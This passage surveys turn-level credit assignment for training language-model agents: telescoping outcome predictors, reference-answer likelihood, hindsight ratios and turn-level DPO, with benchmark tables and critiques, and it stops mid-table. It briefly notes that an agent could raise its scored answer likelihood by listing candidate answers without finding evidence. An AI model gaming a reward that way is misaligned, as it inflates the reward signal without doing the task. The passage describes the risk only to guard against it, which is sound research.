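A trainer can also use predictions to split the outcome into a reward for each turn. Let $g(h)$ be the predicted outcome given the history so far, and let $h_{T+1}$ be the complete transcript. Each turn receives the change in prediction, $c_t = g(h_{t+1}) - g(h_t)$. In the sum over the rollout, every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the credits telescope:

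$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = g(h_{T+1}) - g(h_1)$$

An agent therefore can't collect extra credit by adding pointless turns or by undoing and repeating useful ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced this idea in RUDDER in 2019, before language-model agents. They trained a recurrent network on complete episodes to predict the return, and rewarded each step with the change in the network's prediction.

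Telescoping fixes the sum of the credits but not how they are divided among turns. For example, a predictor that stays at 0.5 until the last turn and then jumps to the right outcome satisfies the formula but gives all the credit to the last turn. If the trainer adds up all the credits from turn $t$ onward, the sum is $g(h_{T+1}) - g(h_t)$. When the final prediction is correct, this equals the credit from a critic with $\lambda = 1$, which includes the randomness of all later turns. Redistribution therefore reduces noise only if the trainer gives a turn's own credit more weight than the credits that follow it.

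SPA-RL adapts the idea to language models. Its estimator, a language model with a small output network, gives each turn a contribution $\hat c_t$, and training minimises

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat c_t - R\Big)^2$$

The running total of the contributions serves as $g$. It starts at zero, so the credits telescope to the predicted outcome. Unlike a predictor trained to forecast the outcome after every turn, the running total needs to be accurate only after the last turn.

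In the search example, two estimators can divide credit differently and still have exactly the same loss, and more data wouldn't distinguish them. One could give the good query 0.75, the bad query 0.25, the right page +0.25 and the wrong page −0.25. The other could give both queries zero and put the whole expected outcome on turn 2, because its input there includes the query. Any preference for the first, informative split must come from the estimator's architecture and training. Fitting the running total after every turn, plus a starting value, to the final outcome would remove the ambiguity.

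In the experiments, Wang, Leong and colleagues first trained a 3B Llama model on expert demonstrations, then let it attempt every training task several times to produce data for the estimator. During PPO they also rewarded every action that the environment could execute. On unseen ALFWorld tasks the success rates were:

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 73.1 |
| PPO | 73.9 |
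| ArCHer | 75.4 |
| SPA-RL, contributions only | 77.6 |
| SPA-RL, executability reward only | 77.6 |
| SPA-RL, both | 79.1 |

On the 134 test tasks, the full method solved seven more than PPO and two more than either half of the method alone. Checking whether actions were executable, which needs no estimator, worked as well as the learned contributions.

The main drawback is having to train a second model and collect rollouts for it. This estimator typically errs by rewarding whatever correlates with success. For example, failed web-research rollouts tend to run longer, so it could learn to subtract a little credit for every extra turn, including the useful ones. It therefore makes sense to compare the estimator on held-out data with a predictor whose only inputs are the task and the turn number. If the running total of the estimator's per-turn contributions predicts the outcome no better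 than this baseline, those contributions provide little information about the agent's choices.

*T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen pretrained regression model, TabPFN, instead of training an estimator. It gives TabPFN states from past successful rollouts, each labelled with the number of turns that remained. A turn in a new rollout then earns credit for reducing the predicted number of turns left before success. The method improved on GRPO on both ALFWorld and WebShop. However, its main version ignores risk because it learns only from successes. A shortcut that works once in ten attempts looks like excellent progress, because the nine failures are never added to the examples. T2SPO's practice of scoring each batch before adding that batch's outcomes to the examples is worth copying, because it makes every prediction a held-out one.

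### The likelihood of a known answer

For many research questions the trainer has the answer itself as well as a success signal. It can then measure whether each turn makes that answer easier to produce. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), use the average log-probability of the $L$ tokens of the reference answer $y$:

$$\ell(h) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h, y_{<j}), \qquad c_t = \ell(h_{t+1}) - \ell(h_t)$$

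These credits also telescope, summing to the final log-probability minus the initial one. They take little compute because the trainer scores all turns in one forward pass. It does this by appending one copy of the answer for each turn to the end of the rollout and restricting each copy's attention to that turn's history. The credits also vary between rollouts that all failed, so a group with no successes still produces an update.

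This approach requires a reference answer, which some tasks don't provide. A unit test can confirm that a patch works without containing the patch, and a customer can be satisfied without there being a correct transcript. If several answers are right, scoring only one of them penalises progress towards the others. In a comparison with GRPO, this approach also uses the reference answer while GRPO uses only the outcome reward, so a gain may come partly from the extra information.

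Raw log-probabilities have an awkward scale. *TRACE* scores answers with a frozen copy of the starting model and credits the relative reduction in the remaining gap:

$$c_t = \log\frac{-\ell(h_t) + \epsilon}{-\ell(h_{t+1}) + \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, as in the experiments, narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a credit of about 0.41, while narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives 0.02. On BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark with a fixed document collection, a 4B model scored 30.0% with GRPO, 32.4% with credit from raw changes in log-probability, and 35.5% with credit from the log-ratio.

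Useful turns don't always raise the answer's likelihood immediately. In the search example, a good query returns links, but the answer may become likelier only when the agent opens the right page. The turn that opens the page then gets credit that belongs partly to the query. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two turns. A moderate window like this reached 35.6%, but the longest window tested scored 28.9%, below GRPO. With averaging, the credits no longer telescope exactly.

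Across four research benchmarks, TRACE averaged 34.0% with the 4B model and 38.1% with a 30B model, compared with 29.5% and 32.5% for GRPO. GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both models, so anchor states did not visibly help on these long searches. Most of the controlled comparisons are single runs, but TRACE outperformed GRPO at both sizes and on all four benchmarks.

IGPO's normalisation subtracts the group's mean gain from every turn's gain before the credits are summed. If the mean gain is positive, an extra turn raises the total only when its own gain exceeds the mean, so the method penalises long rollouts even though the raw credits telescope.

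The agent's own text is a more serious source of error. If the scoring prompt includes its reasoning, the agent can make the answer more likely by listing candidate answers, without finding any evidence. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by scoring the answer from only the question and the documents retrieved so far. The paper also shows how clipping can distort a telescoping sum. Suppose three searches change the log-probability by +4, −3 and 0, for a net gain of +1. If the trainer clips each change to between −2 and +2, the changes sum to zero, so the first search and the rollout as a whole get no credit. The paper's unclipped version beat GRPO by 1.0 percentage points with a 3B model and 4.8 points with a 7B model, averaged over seven question-answering datasets. The method deliberately adds only a small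 credit to the outcome, changing a search turn's advantage by at most 0.2.

*TIPS* uses a separate teacher model to score the answer, and reports an average exact-match score 11.8% higher than PPO's with a 7B model.

In held-out rollouts, total gains should be higher for successes than for failures. In 3,972 rollouts, *CIGPO* (2026) found an average total of 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong ones. The paper cautions that easier questions could produce the same pattern, so comparing successes and failures on the same question is a better test. Rescoring the rollouts with a plausible wrong answer in place of the correct one also helps. If the wrong answer becomes likelier by about as much, the score reflects the documents' topic rather than their evidence.

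Some methods don't need the correct answer. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) clusters the answers from several rollouts by meaning and credits a turn for making its own rollout's cluster more likely. Clusters with more rollouts and better support in the retrieved documents get more weight, but turns that lead to a common wrong answer can still get credit. For conversations with vague user requests, *InfoPO* credits turns whose feedback changes what the agent does next. This suits clarifying questions, but the change isn't always an improvement.

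### Judging actions in hindsight

Hindsight methods ask how likely an action looks once the outcome is known. If successful rollouts contain an action more often than the policy normally writes it, the action probably helped. For a binary outcome, Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$Q(h,a) = \rho(h,a)\,V(h), \qquad \rho(h,a) = \frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}$$

After the good query in the search example, the agent opens the right page half of the time overall and two thirds of the time in episodes that succeed. Dividing two thirds by one half gives 4/3, and multiplying that by the state value of 0.75 gives the correct action value of 1.

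*GraphHCA* (2026) identifies the numerator as the practical difficulty, and the original hindsight method from 2019 trained an auxiliary model to estimate it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome in the prompt and measures how probable the agent's recorded message then becomes. Let $s_t$ be the exponential of the message's average token log-probability divided by a temperature of 5. HCAPO computes

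$$\rho_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{s_t}{\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T} s_k},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right), \qquad Q^{\mathrm H}_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R$$

The method normalises $Q^{\mathrm H}_t$ within the group and adds the result to the GRPO credit. Scoring existing messages takes 8.3% of the training time and needs no second model.

The denominator is a weak substitute for the one in Bayes' rule. Dividing by it compares a message with the other messages in the rollout, not with the same message before the outcome was known. Suppose a routine action has probability 0.95 with or without the outcome, while a crucial one rises from 0.2 to 0.5 once the outcome is known. If each action is a single token, the true ratios are 1 and 2.5. HCAPO gives about 1.06 to the routine action and 0.94 to the crucial one, reversing their order. The true ratio requires the original probability of only the message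 the model wrote. The trainer already computes this for the policy update, although Tan and colleagues call the original probability intractable.

Multiplying by the rollout's own outcome also distorts the estimate, even with exact ratios. The outcome already reflects the action, so the average result is $\rho Q$ instead of $Q$. With $\gamma = 1$, the right page after a good query would get 4/3 and the wrong page 1/3, when their true values are 1 and 1/2. The pages are ranked correctly, but the gap between their values is twice as large as it should be. The 2019 method avoids this by averaging over everything that can follow the state, whichever action comes first.

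HCAPO does little to assign credit within failed trajectories. Their reward is zero, so $Q^{\mathrm H}_t$ is zero at every turn, and the method can't identify the turn that went wrong. A group in which every trajectory fails still provides no learning signal.

The published results are nevertheless good. These are success rates in percent, with the spread over three seeds:

| Benchmark and model | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
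|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 87.0 ± 4.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 2.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 1.0 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 ± 3.7 | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 73.8 ± 2.8 |

Averaging each turn's score with the next one's raised the 7B result on ALFWorld to 96.9% but barely changed the 1.5B result. The baselines come from earlier papers, and most of the differences from GiGPO are within the spread. States also recur often in both environments, so these results don't show how well HCAPO works where anchor states fail. On the search questions, which come closer to that case, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for the 7B model, but the seven scores they list average 47.3%, almost the same as GiGPO's 47.2%.

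It is also unclear how much of the gain over GRPO comes from hindsight. The ratio can change the credit by at most 20%, whereas the discount of 0.95 cuts it by 40% ten turns before the end. Even with every ratio set to 1, HCAPO would add a second outcome term that favours short successes. That alone might explain why its WebShop rollouts settled at about 5.8 turns, compared with about 7.8 under GRPO. The ablation can't separate the two effects because it varies the weight of the whole added term, but a run with the ratio fixed at 1 would separate them.

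To test a hindsight score on held-out rollouts, the trainer can tell the model that every rollout succeeded, including the failures, and check whether turns with high ratios lead to success more often than the state alone would predict. The true ratio must also average to 1 across the messages the policy might write at a given point. The trainer can check this by sampling a few alternative messages without sending them, so the test works even on a live website.

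### Starting with little more than outcomes

If the trainer has only a pass-or-fail signal, a turn-level critic with $\lambda$ close to 1 is the safest of these methods, because its mistakes then reduce efficiency without changing what the policy learns on average. The trainer can use the held-out error to decide when to lower $\lambda$. For research agents with short reference answers, answer likelihood takes less compute and has stronger evidence, provided that the scoring prompt leaves out the agent's reasoning. Redistribution and hindsight need better controls before they should get a large weight in the update. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* develops another option, which derives the turn rewards from a model trained on preferences.

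## Training on preferences between continuations

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one better and one worse. It needs only the order within each pair, not a critic or a numerical reward. Outcomes can supply that order when one attempt at a task succeeds and another attempt at the same task fails. How much credit a single turn receives depends on which two pieces of text the trainer compares.

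### The loss for a single answer

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a short derivation for a model that writes one answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The trainer wants a high reward $r(x,y)$ but also wants the model to stay close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the model as it was before preference training. It therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

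The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After the good query in the search example, the right page has an expected reward of 1 and the wrong page 1/2. If the initial policy is equally likely to open either page, the best policy opens the right page 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 0.25$.

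The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so the trainer can't compute it. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which $y^+$ beats $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, with the margin

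$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

and each update moves the weights along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the log-probability gradients of the better and the worse answer.

The bracket contrasts a better sample with a worse one, as in GRPO's update for binary rewards, but the weight is different. It starts at $\beta/2$ and falls to about $0.05\beta$ once the margin reaches 3, so pairs the model has already learned to separate have little further effect.

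The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse answer's log-probability falls faster. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a summarisation model and showed why it is common. Averaged over the reference policy's answers, the log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the two policies differ. If the reference policy first learned to imitate the better answers, those answers must become less likely on average.

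Outcome labels also fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly. With rewards of 1 and 0, a success should beat a failure in 73% of comparisons under the model, but labelling pairs by outcome makes the success win every time. No finite margin then minimises the loss on such a pair, so the learning rate and the number of updates limit the drift from the reference policy more than $\beta$ does.

### From answers to turns

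For an agent, the simplest pair is a successful and a failed rollout of the same prompt. Write $d_t$ for the log-ratio of one message:

$$d_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The margin becomes $\beta\big(\sum_t d_t^+ - \sum_t d_t^-\big)$. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out when this is legitimate. Let $Q^*$ and $V^*$ be the action and state values of the policy that best trades reward against the penalty, with the penalty included. Working backward from the last turn, the single-answer solution applies at every history, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward:

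$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = Q^*(h_t, a_t) - V^*(h_t)$$

Here $V^*(h_t)$ is the normalising term $\beta \log Z(h_t)$. It depends on the history, so two single turns are comparable only if they start from the same history. In the search example, opening the right page after a bad query and opening the wrong page after a good query both lead to success half of the time. Judged by their outcomes, the two choices look equally good, although the first was the better option after its query and the second was the worse.

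Complete rollouts share only the prompt, but the later normalising terms mostly cancel within each rollout. Since $Q^*(h_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $V^*(h_{t+1})$ over the environment's replies, adding up the turns gives

$$R(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} + V^*(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^*(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t} V^*(h_{t+1})\Big]$$

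where $V^*(h_{T+1})$ is the outcome. The term $V^*(x)$ cancels between two rollouts of the same prompt. The last sum is the luck in the environment's replies, and it vanishes only if each reply is fully determined by the history and the message. A Python interpreter usually meets this condition. A person or another language model does not, and Xiong and colleagues warn that the loss is then biased. Rollouts 3 and 4 of the search example contain the same two choices and differ only in what the search service supplied. A pair made from them would teach the model to prefer the wording of rollout 3.

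The margin should exclude the environment's own tokens. The environment produces them with the same probability under both policies, so their terms cancel. If the trainer instead scores them with the language model, the terms no longer cancel, and DPO trains the model to assign higher probability to tool outputs that appear in successes and lower probability to those in failures.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with up to six turns and a Python interpreter. They sampled 30 rollouts per problem, paired a random correct one with a random incorrect one, and repeated the process for three rounds. With a 7B Gemma model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.5% to 83.9% with masking and to 81.7% without it. On the harder MATH set it rose from 46.1% to 51.2% and 48.9%. Masking helped all four base models on both test sets, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. These gains also depended on replacing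 the reference policy after each round with the latest model. With the original reference throughout, the Gemma model reached only 79.9% and 48.0%. (Anyone implementing the method should derive the loss rather than copy it, because the printed formula swaps the winner and the loser.)

Comparing whole rollouts still gives every turn in a rollout the same weight, whatever it contributed, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out.

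### Rollouts of different lengths

The formula above holds even if the two rollouts have different numbers of turns. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that ordinary DPO is unsuitable for multi-turn tasks because the normalising term depends on the state. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the agent visits each state-action pair, rather than changes in its choices at each state.

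This replaces the many normalising terms with a single constant $Z$. But the constant enters once per turn, with a discount $\gamma$, so it cancels only between rollouts of equal length. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each rollout's total by the sum of its discount factors. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T^+} \phi(t, T^+)\, d_t^+ - \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} \phi(t, T^-)\, d_t^-\right], \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t+1})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

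The first turn always has a weight of 1. In a ten-turn rollout, the last turn has a weight of about 0.06 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 0.1 for any $\gamma$.

The argument against ordinary DPO doesn't account for the cancellation within each rollout, which requires deterministic replies but not rollouts of equal length. DMPO's derivation is also inexact. Each history extends a shorter one, so the agent can't visit it more often than the shorter one, and the ideal visit frequencies may be unattainable. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their loss a good approximation.

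The weighting depends on a turn's position, not on what the agent did there, but it can still be useful when the later turns of failed rollouts are mostly noise. Shi and colleagues took expert demonstrations as winners and the model's own attempts as losers, including some that ended in repeated actions or meaningless words. With Llama-2-7B, DMPO raised the average reward on WebShop from 0.641 to 0.666 but lowered it from 0.474 to 0.433 on the familiar ALFWorld tasks. With Mistral-7B, the two losses gave rewards within about 0.02 of each other on every test set. Smaller values of $\gamma$ worked best with the noisy losers and larger ones after filtering, which suggests that DMPO gained by giving little weight to the broken endings.

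### Making pairs from outcomes

To credit a single turn, the trainer compares continuations from the same history. Outcomes alone are enough to build such pairs:

1. Pick a turn in a recorded rollout and restore the environment to its state before that turn.
2. Sample several new messages from the current policy.
3. Continue from each message to the end of the task several times, and record its success rate.
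4. Keep one message with a high rate and one with a low rate.
5. Apply DPO to these two messages, with the shared history as the prompt.

After the good query in the search example, choosing the right page succeeds every time and choosing the wrong page succeeds half the time, so the trainer gets the pair "right page over wrong page". After the bad query, the right page succeeds half the time and the wrong page never does. If the trainer samples one continuation for each page, both fail half the time, and when both fail it gets no pair from that node, which is the preference version of a silent group.

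Using one continuation per message also changes what DPO learns. Suppose two messages have success rates $p$ and $q$, and the trainer keeps only the comparisons in which exactly one succeeds. The first message then wins a share of

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

The reward that DPO fits is therefore the log-odds of success instead of the success rate. It ranks the messages correctly but gives more weight to differences between success rates near 0 or 1. An improvement from 98% to 99% raises the reward about as much as one from 50% to 67%. For the two queries in turn 1, with success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, the good query is preferred in 90% of the usable pairs. The bad query is preferred in the rest because of luck or the later choice of page.

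More continuations make each score more accurate, but picking the messages with the highest and lowest scores reintroduces some error. Suppose four messages are equally good and each succeeds half of the time. With eight continuations of each, the highest and lowest success counts still differ by about three on average. Requiring a larger gap, or checking the chosen pair with fresh continuations, removes many of the pairs that differ only by chance. Generating the 32 continuations also takes a lot of compute.

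Much of the early work on such pairs, in 2024, was on written mathematics, which has no environment to restore. According to Xiong and colleagues' review, some groups estimated the value of each reasoning step with Monte Carlo tree search, while others asked GPT-4 to find the first wrong step, as in Step-DPO. For agents, Zhang proves that the average difference between two branches is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both start from the same restored state, including its hidden parts, and then follow the same protocol.

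Later methods apply the idea to agents' decisions. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trains an agent to decide whether to invoke a skill from a list. At a decision point, the trainer forces one branch to use the skill and the other to skip it, ranks the two by outcome and efficiency, and applies DPO to the first $n$ messages after the fork. Increasing $n$ spreads credit beyond the decision to later turns, where the branches no longer share a history. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) applies step-level DPO in rounds and samples each round's pairs from the latest policy, so that they reflect the model's current mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes two methods that compare units larger than a turn. SDPO uses key segments of an interaction, and HPL uses groups of related actions.

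### Ranking messages without finishing the task

A trainer doesn't need to generate continuations if something else can rank the messages. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic that is given information hidden from the agent. The agent has to write a Python function and has up to ten rounds to question a simulated colleague about it. It succeeds only if the function passes ten hidden unit tests. The critic is given the reference solution as well as the conversation, so it can judge whether a question is about something that matters for the solution.

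Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on pairs of complete conversations for the same task, labelled by outcome. Its score for a turn is the average log-ratio of the message's tokens. For each turn in the recorded conversations, the current policy then wrote 16 alternative messages. The critic ranked them, and the trainer drew a winner at random from the top half and a loser from the bottom half. DPO on these pairs needed no further conversations. On 1,000 test tasks, Llama-3.1-8B had the following success rates:

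| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a numerical output layer | 36.2 |
| SWEET-RL, critic that sums log-ratios instead of averaging | 3.6 |

The six-point gain over ordinary DPO is larger than sampling error on 1,000 tasks would explain, but it depends on the reference solution. Without that solution, the turn-level method did worse than comparing whole conversations, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using privileged information than for using turn-level preferences from outcomes alone. The critic also needed a lot of data, and with 3,000 training conversations SWEET-RL was still behind ordinary DPO.

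The collapse in the last row happened because messages kept getting shorter. They probably shrank because log-ratios are negative on average, as the KL identity above implies, so summing them over tokens tends to penalise longer messages.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) takes the better message from an expert demonstration. At each expert turn, the current model proposes four actions. The trainer discards any that match the expert's decision and uses the most probable of the rest as the worse message. It never executes the proposed actions. An added imitation loss keeps the expert's action from losing probability, which DPO alone would allow.

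On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, a 9B model reached 41.4%, compared with 21.7% for imitation alone and 40.0% for GRPO. The method matched GRPO without running any rollouts, which is a good result, but the extra information comes from the expert. It also counts every departure from the demonstration as a mistake, even though looking up a customer by email may work as well as asking for an order number.

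If the preferred and rejected actions are in different formats, DPO may train the model to prefer a format instead of a decision. Chen and Yuille therefore write both actions in the same format and vary that format during training. The same precaution applies to pairs built from outcomes.

### Reading turn rewards from a preference-trained model

DPO can also work in reverse. Instead of deploying the trained model, the trainer can use its log-ratios to score the turns of another policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived what these scores mean. For the optimal policy,

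$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = r_t + V^*(h_{t+1}) - V^*(h_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$. With an outcome-only reward, $r_t$ is zero before the last turn, and the log-ratio is simply the change in value. A model trained only to rank complete rollouts can therefore, in principle, assign credit to each turn.

This has an advantage over SPA-RL, whose estimator could give both queries zero credit and assign the whole expected outcome to turn 2. Log-ratios that fit the outcomes can't do this, because the model's probabilities must sum to one at every history. If both queries had zero credit, the page choices after a good query would need more credit on average than those after a bad one, which the sum-to-one constraint rules out.

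The result requires that both rollouts in a pair start from the same prompt and run to the end, that the environment is deterministic, and that training has found the optimal policy. Even then, $V^*$ is the value under the optimal policy, not the current one. In the search example with $\beta = 0.25$, using expected outcomes in place of random ones, the log-ratio credit is +0.14 for the good query and −0.36 for the bad one, while their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. The gap between the two credits is correct, but both are 0.11 lower than the advantages because the optimal policy would usually write the good query anyway. At $\beta = 1$ the credits are +0.22 and −0.28. As $\beta$ grows, they approach the advantages under the reference policy.

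That paper's empirical support is a demonstration on single-turn summaries. Rafailov and colleagues inserted a false salary and a false job level into a summary of a Reddit post, and the log-ratios singled out the false words. They describe the result as an early sign that needs a larger study.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* tested the idea on agents with a method called iStar. After each batch of rollouts, the trainer pairs successes with failures and updates a separate scoring model using trajectory-level DPO. The reference policy is the latest snapshot of the agent, not a fixed early copy. This is a sensible choice, since it ties the credits to the policy that needs them. The trainer normalises the log-ratios over all the turns in a group and adds them, with a fixed weight, to the trajectory-level credit. These are the success rates in percent with 7B models,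 over three seeds, using each method's best validation score:

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The improvement over RLOO is clear on both tasks, but the lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the spread between seeds. In a single-seed ablation on WebShop, outcome-only RLOO scored 76.6%. Scoring individual tokens raised this to 82.0%, and scoring whole turns raised it to 89.1%. Adding the turn scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, so keeping the two kinds of credit separate until the end seems to help.

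iStar's theory has no term for random replies. That omission is harmless in Sokoban, where every move has a fixed result, but not in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations in which the other speaker is also a language model. The reported gains there of "14%" and "48%" on the hard scenarios are in fact 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. In relative terms they are about 2% and 7%. The larger one is well outside the spread between seeds, so the scores can still be useful when the replies are random, although the derivation no longer guarantees that they measure a turn's contribution.

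## When group-relative and preference updates coincide

GRPO makes successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely, and DPO does the same with one pair at a time. In the Tree-GRPO abstract, Ji and colleagues write that the within-tree objective "is equivalent to that of step-level direct preference learning". Their Proposition 3.1 makes a weaker claim, that under one assumption the two gradients have the same form but different weights. This doesn't make the methods interchangeable, and the result depends mostly on that assumption.

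### The proposition and its two weights

Take a node in the tree, meaning a history from which the model continues to the end of the task. The proposition assumes that only two continuations are possible, a winning one with reward 1 and a losing one with reward 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy writes the winning one, so that the losing one has probability $1-p$. Each continuation may contain many turns, and $p$ is the product of their probabilities. Now define

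$$D = \nabla_\theta \log p - \nabla_\theta \log(1-p)$$

According to the proposition, the gradients of step-level DPO and within-tree GRPO both have the form $w D$ and differ only in the weight $w$.

For DPO, Ji and colleagues set the temperature $\beta$ to 1 and leave out the reference policy. The margin is then the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the trainer maximises $\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss:

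$$m = \log p - \log(1-p)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \log \sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m = \sigma(-m)\,D$$

$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{p}{1-p}} = 1-p$$

The weight of step-level DPO is therefore $1-p$.

For within-tree GRPO, the derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation and uses the exact expected reward as the baseline. That baseline is $p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$, so the winning continuation gets the credit $1-p$ and the losing one gets $-p$. The policy writes them with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, which makes the expected update

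$$p\,(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log p + (1-p)(-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log(1-p) = p(1-p)\,D$$

The weight of within-tree GRPO is $p(1-p)$. Both derivations are correct.

### Why the forms had to match

With only two continuations, making one more likely always makes the other less likely by the same amount. The two terms in $D$ therefore point along the same line:

$$D = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} + \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}$$

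Substituting this into the two gradients shows what each method maximises:

$$(1-p)\,D = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p, \qquad p(1-p)\,D = \nabla_\theta p$$

DPO raises $\log p$ and GRPO raises $p$. More generally, if $f$ is any increasing function with derivative $f'$, then

$$\nabla_\theta f(p) = f'(p)\,\nabla_\theta p = f'(p)\,p(1-p)\,D$$

Every method that raises some increasing function of $p$ thus has the form in the proposition, even if it never compares continuations. Since $\sigma(m) = p$ here, the DPO loss is exactly $-\log p$, which is also the loss for imitating the winning continuation and ignoring the losing one. REINFORCE without a baseline also has this form, because its expected update is $\nabla_\theta p$. The methods share this form because there are only two continuations, so we can learn little from it about what GRPO and DPO have in common.

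Part of the result holds more generally. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several training methods for binary rewards follow the gradient of an increasing function of the success probability, however many answers the model could write. In this general case, $p$ is the total probability of success, and $D$ is the average log-probability gradient of the successes minus that of the failures. GRPO's weight of $p(1-p)$ is still correct, but DPO's weight of $1-p$ is not, because its actual weight depends on the probabilities of the two texts in the pair.

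The proposition also isn't evidence that within-tree credit works as well as step-level DPO. Ji and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, GSPO and prompting but never trained a DPO baseline.

### Which nodes get the most weight

In training, Ji and colleagues did divide by the standard deviation. In large groups this changes the weight to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the objective to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, as it does for whole prompts. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, set out the two GRPO weights side by side for whole responses. With DPO added, the weights at a node are:

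| Method | Objective | Weight on $D$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
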